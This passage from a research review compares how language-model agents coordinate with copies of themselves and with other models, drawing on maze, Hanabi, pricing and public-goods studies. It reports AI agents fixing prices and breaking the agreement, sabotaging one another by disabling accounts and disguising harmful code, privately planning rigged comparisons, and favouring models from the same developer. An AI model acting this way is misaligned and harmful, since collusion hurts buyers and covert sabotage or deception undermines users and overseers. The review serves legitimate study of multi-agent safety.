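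Averaging the same-model results would have underestimated collusion in some mixed markets and overestimated it in others. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised collusion far above the level among DeepSeek copies, while the market with one firm of each model was close to competitive, with an average price of 1.41. Over all the runs, collusion averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

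The individual differences are uncertain too. None of the seven is statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for seven comparisons, although the market with one of each model narrowly passes another test. Lee used one prompt and set each model to the least reasoning its provider allows, so stronger models might behave differently.

The mixture may matter because the agents opened at different prices, with every Gemini firm starting at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped responding to rivals. Markets therefore tended to stay at the prices they had reached by then, and markets with two Gemini firms had started higher. GPT firms kept making small adjustments, so only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

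In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini kept prices high but gained less than DeepSeek. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, while profits, by the same index, reached 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. Against copies, the figures were 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek, so someone relying on a copy test would have expected Gemini to earn more. Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee notes that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained less than the firms that followed it.

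### A price agreement between three developers' models

The firms in these markets could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench Arena, where agents operate competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. TechFeed describes a round from July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. The agents knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

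The models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This made it the cheapest seller and reduced its $0.65 margin on each bottle by less than 2%. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports that Sol proposed the minimum price and soon sold below it.

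Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 had led the leaderboard for running a business without competing agents, averaging about $11,182 over five runs. One competitive round is too little to establish a ranking, and it doesn't show whether three copies of Sol would have kept the agreement.

Andon Labs' earlier rounds suggest that the outcome depends on which models take part. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a company post from June 2026, reports five competitive runs in which only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 described one plan as "technically collusion" and went ahead with it. In an even earlier round, according to the unofficial site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2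 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Across these rounds, one OpenAI model joined a price agreement, a later one refused every invitation, and the next proposed an agreement and broke it.

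## Whether the gap appears when different language models work together

The cooperative agents that failed with strangers in Hanabi and Overcooked had mostly learned one game by playing it with copies of themselves, whereas language models learn mainly from text written by people. Several studies have given different language models a common goal, unlike in bargaining and pricing, where their interests conflict. Mixed pairs usually scored between what each model scored with a copy of itself, and no drop was as severe as the collapse in Hanabi. The studies are small, though, and their results disagree on several points.

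### Why language models might do better with strangers

Language models from rival developers have probably read much of the same text, so each is likely to describe a map or a timetable in ways the others have seen before. They can also ask each other what a message means, which Hanabi agents can't do.

However, Davidson and colleagues point out that sharing a language doesn't guarantee a shared frame of reference. The same text contains several conventions for the same thing. For example, (2, 3) usually means row 2, column 3 in a matrix, but on a graph it means two steps across and three up. Developers also tune their models differently, which may affect how readily a model asks questions or accepts a partner's claim.

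Measuring the gap is harder with language models because they differ so much in skill. If a strong model scores 0.9 with its copy, a weak one scores 0.4 and the two together score 0.65, the strong model has lost 0.25 and the weak one has gained 0.25. Averaging over both models and both speaking orders gives

gap = ½[J(A, A) + J(B, B)] − ½[J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

The first term is the average of the two copy scores. The gap is zero in this example and 2 for the handshake and fist-bump policies.

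The midpoint is a rough benchmark. If a task needs just one competent partner, a mixed pair can beat the midpoint. If one mistake by either partner ruins the result, the pair can fall below it even when the two models communicate perfectly. A mixed pair that does worse than both sets of copies is therefore better evidence of incompatibility than one that only falls below the midpoint.

### The split maze

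*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), an earlier benchmark by some of the maze study's researchers, scored models against both copies of themselves and other models. Davidson and colleagues note that negotiators often have reasons to withhold information or deceive. So a poor result in a mixed negotiation may come from strategy rather than misunderstanding. Agents in the maze don't have those reasons, because both are trying to reach the goal.

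The two half-maps together show the whole maze, and the agents choose how to describe it. A third model extracts the agreed route from their conversation. A program then checks the route under many possible coordinate systems, so a pair isn't penalized for using an unusual system consistently.

The main score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75. A pair that ends farther from the goal than it started scores below zero.

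Half the 32 models solved nearly every maze alone when they could see the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when the same information was spread over two partial maps. Almost all did reliably worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves, including some that were excellent alone. GPT-5 scored 0.99 with its copy, but GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 and completed only 1% of the mazes.

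Successful pairs usually shared their maps early and agreed on how to refer to positions. In an analysis of about 2,600 conversations, pairs that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for pairs that planned one step at a time. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps. These are correlations, and stronger models were also more likely to plan ahead, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in working with any partner, including a copy.

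### Copies that misread each other's coordinates

One failure between two copies of Grok 3 looks like the clashes of convention in Hanabi. The first agent described its map in (row, column) coordinates without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). Neither agent noticed because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in both systems.

The first agent could see that the cell at row 1, column 2 was open and reported (1, 2) as a path. The second agent read (1, 2) as column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall. Both maps were correct, but the agents were talking about different cells. The first agent made things worse by also reporting (2, 1) as a path, although that cell was hidden on its map.

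Copies of a self-play agent could not clash in this way, because they share every convention. Two copies of a language model can pick different conventions if the training text supports two, because they see different maps, enter the conversation at different points, and sample their replies with some randomness. Testing a language model with copies of itself therefore already includes some of the misunderstandings that occur between different models, which is one reason to expect a smaller gap between the two kinds of test.

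### Mixed pairs in the maze

The table shows seven of the 33 mixed pairs that Davidson and colleagues tested, each in both speaking orders. The margins of error for the mixed scores are between 0.03 and 0.12.

| Model A and model B | A with a copy | B with a copy | Mixed, A speaks first | Mixed, B speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
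| Grok 4 and Grok 3 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

A mixed pair rarely scores as high as two copies of the stronger model, even though the stronger partner can veto any bad move. But over all 33 pairs, the average mixed score is within 0.01 of the average midpoint, so the cross-play gap in this task is about zero by the formula above.

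GPT-4.1 mini and o3 together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it proposed a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, it explained only what the map's symbols meant, and o3 partly copied its style and planned one move at a time, without trying to establish the whole map.

The imitation also went the other way, with GPT-4.1 mini adopting the row-and-column notation that o3 introduced. Language models can pick up a partner's convention during the conversation, which the Hanabi agents had not learned to do. But a strong model may also pick up a weak partner's bad habits.

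The researchers tested how much a good start matters by letting o3 start the conversation and then replacing it with another copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the score for both weak models tested. At that point o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have given away the solution. Bringing o3 in after two weak copies had already exchanged several messages helped less.

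In 25 of the 33 pairs, the score was higher when the model with the better copy score went first, although many of the differences were small. A copy test can't show this effect, because the same model goes both first and second.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each made more progress on average with a copy of itself than with the other. This is the clearest sign in the study of a real cross-play gap, but it depends on the measure, because the mixed pairs completed mazes slightly more often. They completed 10% of mazes in one order and 7% in the other, while copies of Flash-Lite completed 4% and copies of GPT-4.1 mini 1%.

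A mixed pair's score can depend heavily on which model opens. Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini matched the scores they got with copies of themselves when Grok 3 opened, but when GPT-4.1 mini opened, they scored only 0.16 and completed none of the mazes. A tester who tried only one order would reach the wrong conclusion about this pair.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher with some other models than with a copy of itself. When Gemini 2.5 Flash opened, the two scored 0.86, higher than either model scored with its own copy. When GPT-4.1 opened, Sonnet 4 scored 0.61, compared with 0.55 for copies of GPT-4.1 and 0.48 for copies of Sonnet 4. When Sonnet 4 opened, neither pair scored higher than the better of its two models did with its own copy.

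Part of the explanation is a flaw in the measurement. Two copies of Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid but the scoring program couldn't handle. They also got stuck confirming the last move over and over. Splitting up lowered their score without showing that they worked badly together, so the improvement with different models is probably smaller than it looks.

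To measure conflict, the researchers had two models label disagreements in conversations from 53 pairings, counting each speaking order separately. About half of the conversations contained a disagreement. After adjusting for the models' strength and developer, the odds of a disagreement were 0.60 times as high between copies as between different models. For example, if half of mixed conversations contained a disagreement, about 38% of conversations between copies would.

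The lower disagreement between copies was mainly about facts, such as whether a cell was a wall. Two different models from the same developer also disagreed slightly less than models from different developers (odds ratio 0.83), but that difference could easily be chance.

Fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean better cooperation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok 3 mini recognised the confusion, compared maps and persuaded it to go ahead. If Grok 3 mini had just agreed, the conversation would have been smoother but the route would have been worse. Copies may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. If so, testing a model with copies of itself would understate how often it needs to defend a correct answer.

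### A test with 32 tasks

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven providers on 32 tasks in three groups: spatial tasks such as finding routes, relational tasks such as answering questions about a family tree, and constraint tasks such as scheduling meetings. As in the maze study, each of two agents gets half the information. The "tax" is a model's score when it works alone with all the information, minus the score of two copies that have to share what they know.

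On average, copies lost 28% of the solo score. The loss was 44% on spatial tasks, 24% on relational tasks and 15% on constraint tasks, and it was larger for weaker models. A single agent given both halves kept 93% to 99% of its full-information score, so most of the loss came from having to combine the halves through conversation.

The failures resemble those in the maze. Agents made claims that neither map supported, didn't ask for missing facts, proposed answers before combining the halves, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. In one street-map task with two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls where there were none. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls.

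Sun and colleagues paired one weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with three stronger ones because running every mixed pair would have cost too much. Each pair worked in both orders, and the table averages over all the tasks. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 when paired with a copy of itself. The appendix calls the single-model scores solo scores, but they are lower than the paper's other solo results and fit the main text, which describes them as copy scores.

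| Stronger model | With a copy | Midpoint with GPT-4.1 nano | Mixed, stronger model first | Mixed, GPT-4.1 nano first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

All six mixed scores are above the midpoint of the two models' scores with their own copies, by 0.06 to 0.15. The paper reports the same result as a tax below the midpoint of the two copy taxes, where a lower tax is better. The stronger model does worse than it would with its copy, but the weaker model gains more than the stronger one loses.

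This advantage may not hold on the hardest tasks. The researchers fitted the line y = 1.57x − 0.35, where x is the average loss of the two sets of copies and y is the mixed pair's predicted proportional loss. If copies lose 30% on average, the line predicts a mixed loss of about 12%. The two losses are equal at 61%, and above that the line predicts a larger loss for the mixed pair.

Conversations between different models failed in much the same ways as conversations between copies. A statistical model fitted only to copies predicted the loss from features such as message length and expressions of agreement. It explained 41% of the variation in loss among mixed pairs, compared with about 48% among copies on tasks not used to fit it. On spatial and relational tasks, mixed pairs asked for specific facts more often than copies did. Sun and colleagues suggest that partners in mixed pairs have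 to ask because they differ.

The one pair from the same developer, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, did about as well as the other two pairs. The researchers say a single such pair can't reveal an effect of model family, so the result is weak evidence that sharing a developer makes no difference.

### Language models playing Hanabi

Hanabi allows a closer comparison with reinforcement learning, because players can't ask each other what a hint means. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. The mixed teams played a version in which each agent kept its own notes on the game from turn to turn, without a program to work out what each player knew.

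In this version, teams of Grok 3 mini copies averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3. The researchers then teamed one Grok 3 mini with one to four o4-minis. These mixed teams scored between those two averages, whereas the self-play agents of 2020 had lost most of their points when paired with separately trained partners.

When the stronger model, Grok 3 mini, took a fifth of the turns, the score rose by about 1.7 points. If the gain were proportional to its share of the seats, one Grok 3 mini in a team of five would add about 0.7 points, a fifth of the 3.6-point difference. One careful player may therefore help more than this predicts, for example by not wasting hints or losing lives. The comparison is rough because the 3.6 is an average over all team sizes.

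Ramesh and colleagues call the result preliminary and acknowledge it covers only one pair of models. They also didn't test the reverse case, one o4-mini among several copies of Grok 3 mini, which would show how much a weaker model lowers a strong team's performance.

The language models' scores may have dropped little when different models played together because their scores with copies were already much lower than the self-play agents' had been. Those low scores suggest that the models had no elaborate private codes for an unfamiliar partner to misread. They did have distinct styles, even with identical instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until the team had lost two of its three lives, while Grok 3 mini consistently avoided losing any. Changing the prompt could also change a single model's style.

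This could change if developers trained language models more heavily in groups of copies. The researchers improved a small model with reinforcement learning on rated moves from games played by a stronger model, and suggest continuing its training through self-play. The model would then train regularly with a copy of itself, as the Hanabi agents that developed private codes did.

### What a ranking of copies says about mixed groups

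Yadav and colleagues measure whether models help each other at all, whereas the studies above measure how well they communicate. Ten copies of one model play a 20-round game in which they can share information for free. Each agent always has two tasks. A task requires four of 100 pieces of information, and a public directory lists who has each piece. Only the agent that completes a task earns money from it, but the researchers instruct every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

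The table gives each model's result as a percentage of the 204 tasks completed by a simple program that always asks, shares and submits. In the second test, a program sent all the requests and the agents decided only whether to share. In the third, the program answered every request truthfully, and the agents decided only what to ask for and when to submit.

| Model | Ten copies | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
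|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The first column ranks the models by how well ten copies do together. Choosing models for a mixed group requires different information, because one model's willingness to share can combine with another's skill at asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks sixth with copies of itself, but it shares readily and mostly fails at its own requests and submissions, so it could be one of the most useful members of a group whose other agents ask well. o3 ranks seventh with copies of itself but almost first when the other agents always help it.

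The second and third tests are a step towards mixed partners, since a program takes over part of each agent's role, but they don't show how different models would treat each other. In its private reasoning, o3 often planned to withhold information as a bargaining chip until others replied. Ten copies following that plan may all wait for one another. Among partners that share immediately, o3 might start sharing, or take what it needs and give little back.

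A simple calculation shows how badly averaging the copy scores could mislead. Suppose nine agents follow the ideal program and the tenth asks for everything but never shares. If each agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that a task needs none of the tenth agent's pieces is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.65

About 35% of the other agents' tasks are therefore impossible. Agents can't replace a task until they finish it, so an impossible task blocks its slot for the rest of the game. A slot would ordinarily handle one task every two rounds, or ten in all, but here its expected total is 0.65 + 0.65² + … + 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.8. Each of the nine cooperative agents completes about 3.7 tasks instead of 20. The tenth agent still completes 20 because everyone helps it.

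The group of nine cooperative agents and one withholding agent completes about 53 tasks. Ten cooperative copies would complete about 200 and ten withholding copies almost none, so a weighted average would predict about 180 for the mixed group. The withholding agent also earns more than any other member, although it would do worst in a test with copies of itself. Real models are less extreme. In the original test, o3 answered 60% of requests truthfully. Still, the example shows that one uncooperative model can reduce a group's output by far more than its share of the group suggests.

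Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' general capability and their ranking when tested with copies of themselves (r = 0.16 over eight models). Capability is therefore a poor substitute for testing a mixed group in a task like this, even though the stronger partner usually raised the score in the maze and in Hanabi.

### Where the results conflict

The maze study and *The Collaboration Tax* found different effects of speaking order. Letting the stronger model start usually helped in the maze, sometimes by a wide margin. In the broader set of tasks in *The Collaboration Tax*, the order made almost no difference for two pairs, and GPT-5 did better when the weak model started. An opening message that sets a coordinate system probably matters more in a maze than in a scheduling problem, and averaging over 32 tasks could hide such differences.

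The studies also differ on whether mixed pairs beat the midpoint. All of Sun and colleagues' pairs did, but only some of the maze pairs did. The choice of pairs explains some of the difference. Sun and colleagues paired a weak model with much stronger ones, and several maze pairs of this kind also beat the midpoint, such as GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano and Grok 4 with Grok 3. The maze pairs that did worse than both sets of copies mostly combined two weak models. One exception to this pattern is Claude Opus 4.1, which scored below the midpoint with the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

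The evidence on developers is mixed too. In the maze, the 21 pairs from the same developer averaged about 0.02 above their midpoints, and the 12 pairs from different developers averaged about 0.01 below. Without the three cross-developer pairs that include Claude Sonnet 4, whose copy score is doubtful, the cross-developer average is about 0.05 below. Models from different developers may therefore do slightly worse together. But eight of the remaining nine pairs include GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference may come from how those two models cooperate.

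None of these studies tested the strongest models from different developers together. In the maze, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 worked only with models from their own provider, and Sun and colleagues did not pair strong models with each other. Such a test would also need a harder task, because GPT-5 and its copy already solve almost every six-by-six maze and score only slightly lower on ten-by-ten ones. If both models score close to the maximum with their copies and with each other, the test can't show whether they would still understand each other on a harder problem.

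## How copies of one language model act alike

In the maze, agents succeed by understanding each other. In many other settings they hardly talk, and the result depends on how many of them do the same thing at once. Copies of one model tend to act more alike than a mixed group would, which can make them look better or worse than the mixed group in a test, depending on the task.

### Ten agents and a shared resource

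Suppose ten agents share a computer system, and each overuses it with probability 0.2. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten overuse it together is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they always choose alike, the chance is one in five. An average of two agents overuse the system in both cases, so a tester who records only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

Whether acting alike helps or hurts depends on how much overuse the system can stand.

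| The system fails if | Agents choose independently | Agents always choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| at least one agent overuses it | 89% | 20% |
| at least five agents overuse it | 3% | 20% |
| all ten agents overuse it | 0.00001% | 20% |

If the agents in a mixed group behaved independently of one another, a test on copies of one model would make a fragile system look safer than it is and a robust one look more dangerous than it is.

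Copies have the same policy, so they have the same probability of overusing the system in the same situation. That alone does not make them act together. Two fair coins have the same probability of landing heads, yet they land independently, and each copy of a language model normally makes its own random draws when it writes. The correlation arises because the probability changes with the situation. Let p(x) be the model's probability of overuse in situation x. If n copies face the same situation and draw independently, then

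P(all n overuse) = E[p(x)ⁿ]

where E is the average over situations. Suppose the model always overuses the system when the queue looks long, which happens a fifth of the time, and never does otherwise. The average is still 0.2, but the copies all see the same queue and all react to it. In a milder case, p(x) is 0.6 in a third of situations and 0 in the rest. The average is again 0.2, and all ten copies overuse the system about once in 500 trials, roughly 20,000 times as often as independent agents would.

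Agents from different developers can also react alike to the same situation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models trading in a simulated market, splits correlated behaviour into the effects of a shared model family, the effects of a shared environment, and noise specific to each agent. Replacing some copies with other models reduces only the model-family part. In the simulation, the environment part came mainly from giving every agent the same starting portfolio, so agents ran out of cash or stock at similar times and responded similarly, whatever their model. A tester who sees copies act alike should therefore vary their starting conditions before attributing the behaviour to the shared model.

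### Four copies with one identifier

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how a shared detail in the prompt can correlate the choices of a model's copies. Four copies each decide whether to participate in an activity, without communicating. The target is for a third of them to participate, and the group's loss is (f − 1/3)², where f is the share that does. If each copy participates independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056. If all four always make the same choice, and participate a third of the time, it is 0.222.

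The prompt included a long random identifier unrelated to the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they had converted it into a number between 0 and 1 and participated when the number was below 1/3. This works well if each copy has its own identifier, because the identifier is then a private random draw. The average loss was 0.041 to 0.051 with private identifiers or private random numbers.

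When all four copies received the same identifier, the average participation rate stayed the same, but 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous. If the copies had chosen independently, 19% and 22% of the groups would have been unanimous. The loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, more than three times the value for independent agents.

The copies acted together when the prompt contained something they could all use to decide, such as a shared identifier. Identical prompts alone were not enough to cause this, since Sol's groups without any identifier were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent choices at its participation rate. Telling the copies to choose at random and independently of the other agents made unanimity less common, but 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

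Identifiers that differ can also cause trouble if they share a structure. Ezaki and colleagues gave the copies a standard type of identifier that begins with its creation time, and created them all in the same millisecond. All of these identifiers were far below 1/3 when read as numbers, and more than 90% of the copies participated. A developer who tested the group only with fully random private identifiers would have missed both failures, even if the test used the exact model to be deployed.

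### When matching pays and when it costs

Acting alike helps when agents need to make the same choice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, any valid answer earned the reward. In another, two players had to give the same answer, and in a third they had to give different ones. Players could not communicate. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

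| Reward | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 3.5% | 27% |

Copies did much better than people at matching and much worse at staying apart. Pairs of different models showed a weaker form of the same pattern. A copy test would therefore overstate how well a mixed group of models can converge on a meeting point and how often its members would choose the same place when they need to stay apart.

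Choosing different answers should be easier than matching. A player who picks evenly at random among n answers avoids any partner with probability (n − 1)/n, which is about 96% for the letters of the alphabet. The models' written reasoning often included the point that they should choose something obscure, but the same reasoning can presumably lead two copies to the same obscure answer. The models did better when the researchers told them to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped them choose different answers but made them worse at matching.

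Being copies of one model may help agents less in larger groups. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen models play one-shot games without communication and told them that the other players ran on the same model. In two-player games, two models consistently did better than the equilibrium predicts for players who cannot coordinate, while most open-weight models made only partial gains. Performance fell substantially in teams of four or more, particularly when each agent had many actions to choose from.

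### Anthropic's groups of Claude agents

In August 2026, Anthropic described several experiments in which groups of Claude agents behaved similarly. Thirty agents started building a computer game together at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branches of the code repository the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

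Choosing the same name does little harm, but acting at the same time can cause problems when agents compete for something limited. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This is the shared-resource problem with real agents, but there was no mixed group for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much of the excess came from using one model.

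In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. A mixed group might not have defected all at once, but it is less clear whether it would have earned more, because one early defector can also end cooperation for everyone.

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Copies have an advantage in matching prices because each is likely to find the same price attractive. In Lee's markets, mixing models from several developers raised collusion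 in some combinations and lowered it in others.

Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claudes. But it still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Copies can also clash if their users want different things. Anthropic had three instances of the same model rewrite one piece of server software in a new programming language, but assigned each a different language. Each instance started with no information about the other two. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

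All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. The researchers classified a conflict as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. Some conflicts never settled.

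With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and let the fastest win. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, privately planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for.

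The 98% figure may not carry over to a mixed group. A truce needs every agent's agreement, but one agent can end the conflict by locking the others out. Two Mythos 5 agents might offer a truce that an Opus 4.6 agent ignores. Mythos models also often locked the others out before making peace, so a stronger model could win the conflict before a weaker one could negotiate. The experiment shows how three agents resolve a conflict when they all handle it the same way, but a customer's agents may meet agents that handle it differently.

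### Telling a model that its partner is itself

In most of these experiments, the copies act alike whether or not they know they are copies. A model may also behave differently because it believes it is dealing with itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it evenly. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it earns more by keeping everything. But two players who contribute everything earn 16 points each, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

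The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing a model with their own name. In the first two experiments the second statement was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Some prompts asked the models to prioritise the common good and others their own payoff. In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models of their opponent each round and stopped asking for their reasoning. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model was told it was playing itself.

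| Model | Experiment 1, both cooperative | Experiment 1, both selfish | Experiment 2, both cooperative | Experiment 2, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, models with cooperative instructions gave less to a supposed copy, and models with selfish instructions gave more. In the second experiment, the effects were much smaller, some reversed, and some were not statistically significant. How the researchers mentioned the partner's identity thus mattered about as much as the identity itself.

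The third experiment used four real copies. Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions now gave up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew the others were copies. Long and Teplica found significant differences in only 7 of this experiment's 12 cases, and they caution that a small game with nothing at stake provides little evidence about real deployments.

In a newer study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Instead of naming the other player, they told each model how similar it was to that player, from 0% to 100%. Without a similarity score, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and each reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked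 at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the partner is certain to make the same choice, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the partner copies the player's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 3s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. If the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating still earns 3s on average but defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better only when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

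This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Supporters of evidential decision theory accept it because a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar partner will do, while supporters of causal decision theory reject it and defect. According to Kundu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, which favours defection even at 100% similarity.

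Two findings complicate any test that reveals the partner's identity. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning consistently judged it very similar to their own. In a mixed population, a model might therefore cooperate with a different model that it mistakes for a near-copy. If that other model defects regardless, as GPT-5.4 mini did, the cooperating model does worse than the copy test suggested.

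The partner's identity matters less in games without a conflict of interest. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were facing an identical copy or another person, the models' written reasoning changed noticeably, but their average results hardly did. What a tester tells the agents about their partners can therefore affect the results, especially when the agents could gain from defecting.

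### Favouring models from the same developer

Models may treat other models from the same developer differently, even without being told which models those are. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven different models play under anonymous names, and some can come from the same developer. They talk in private pairs, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain.

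Across 999 games with 49 models, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8) to back a finalist from its own developer, after adjusting for how popular each developer's finalists were with other voters. The preference was strongest for OpenAI models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic models it was 3.7 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the estimates for Google (10.4) and xAI (7.5) were also too uncertain to rule out zero.

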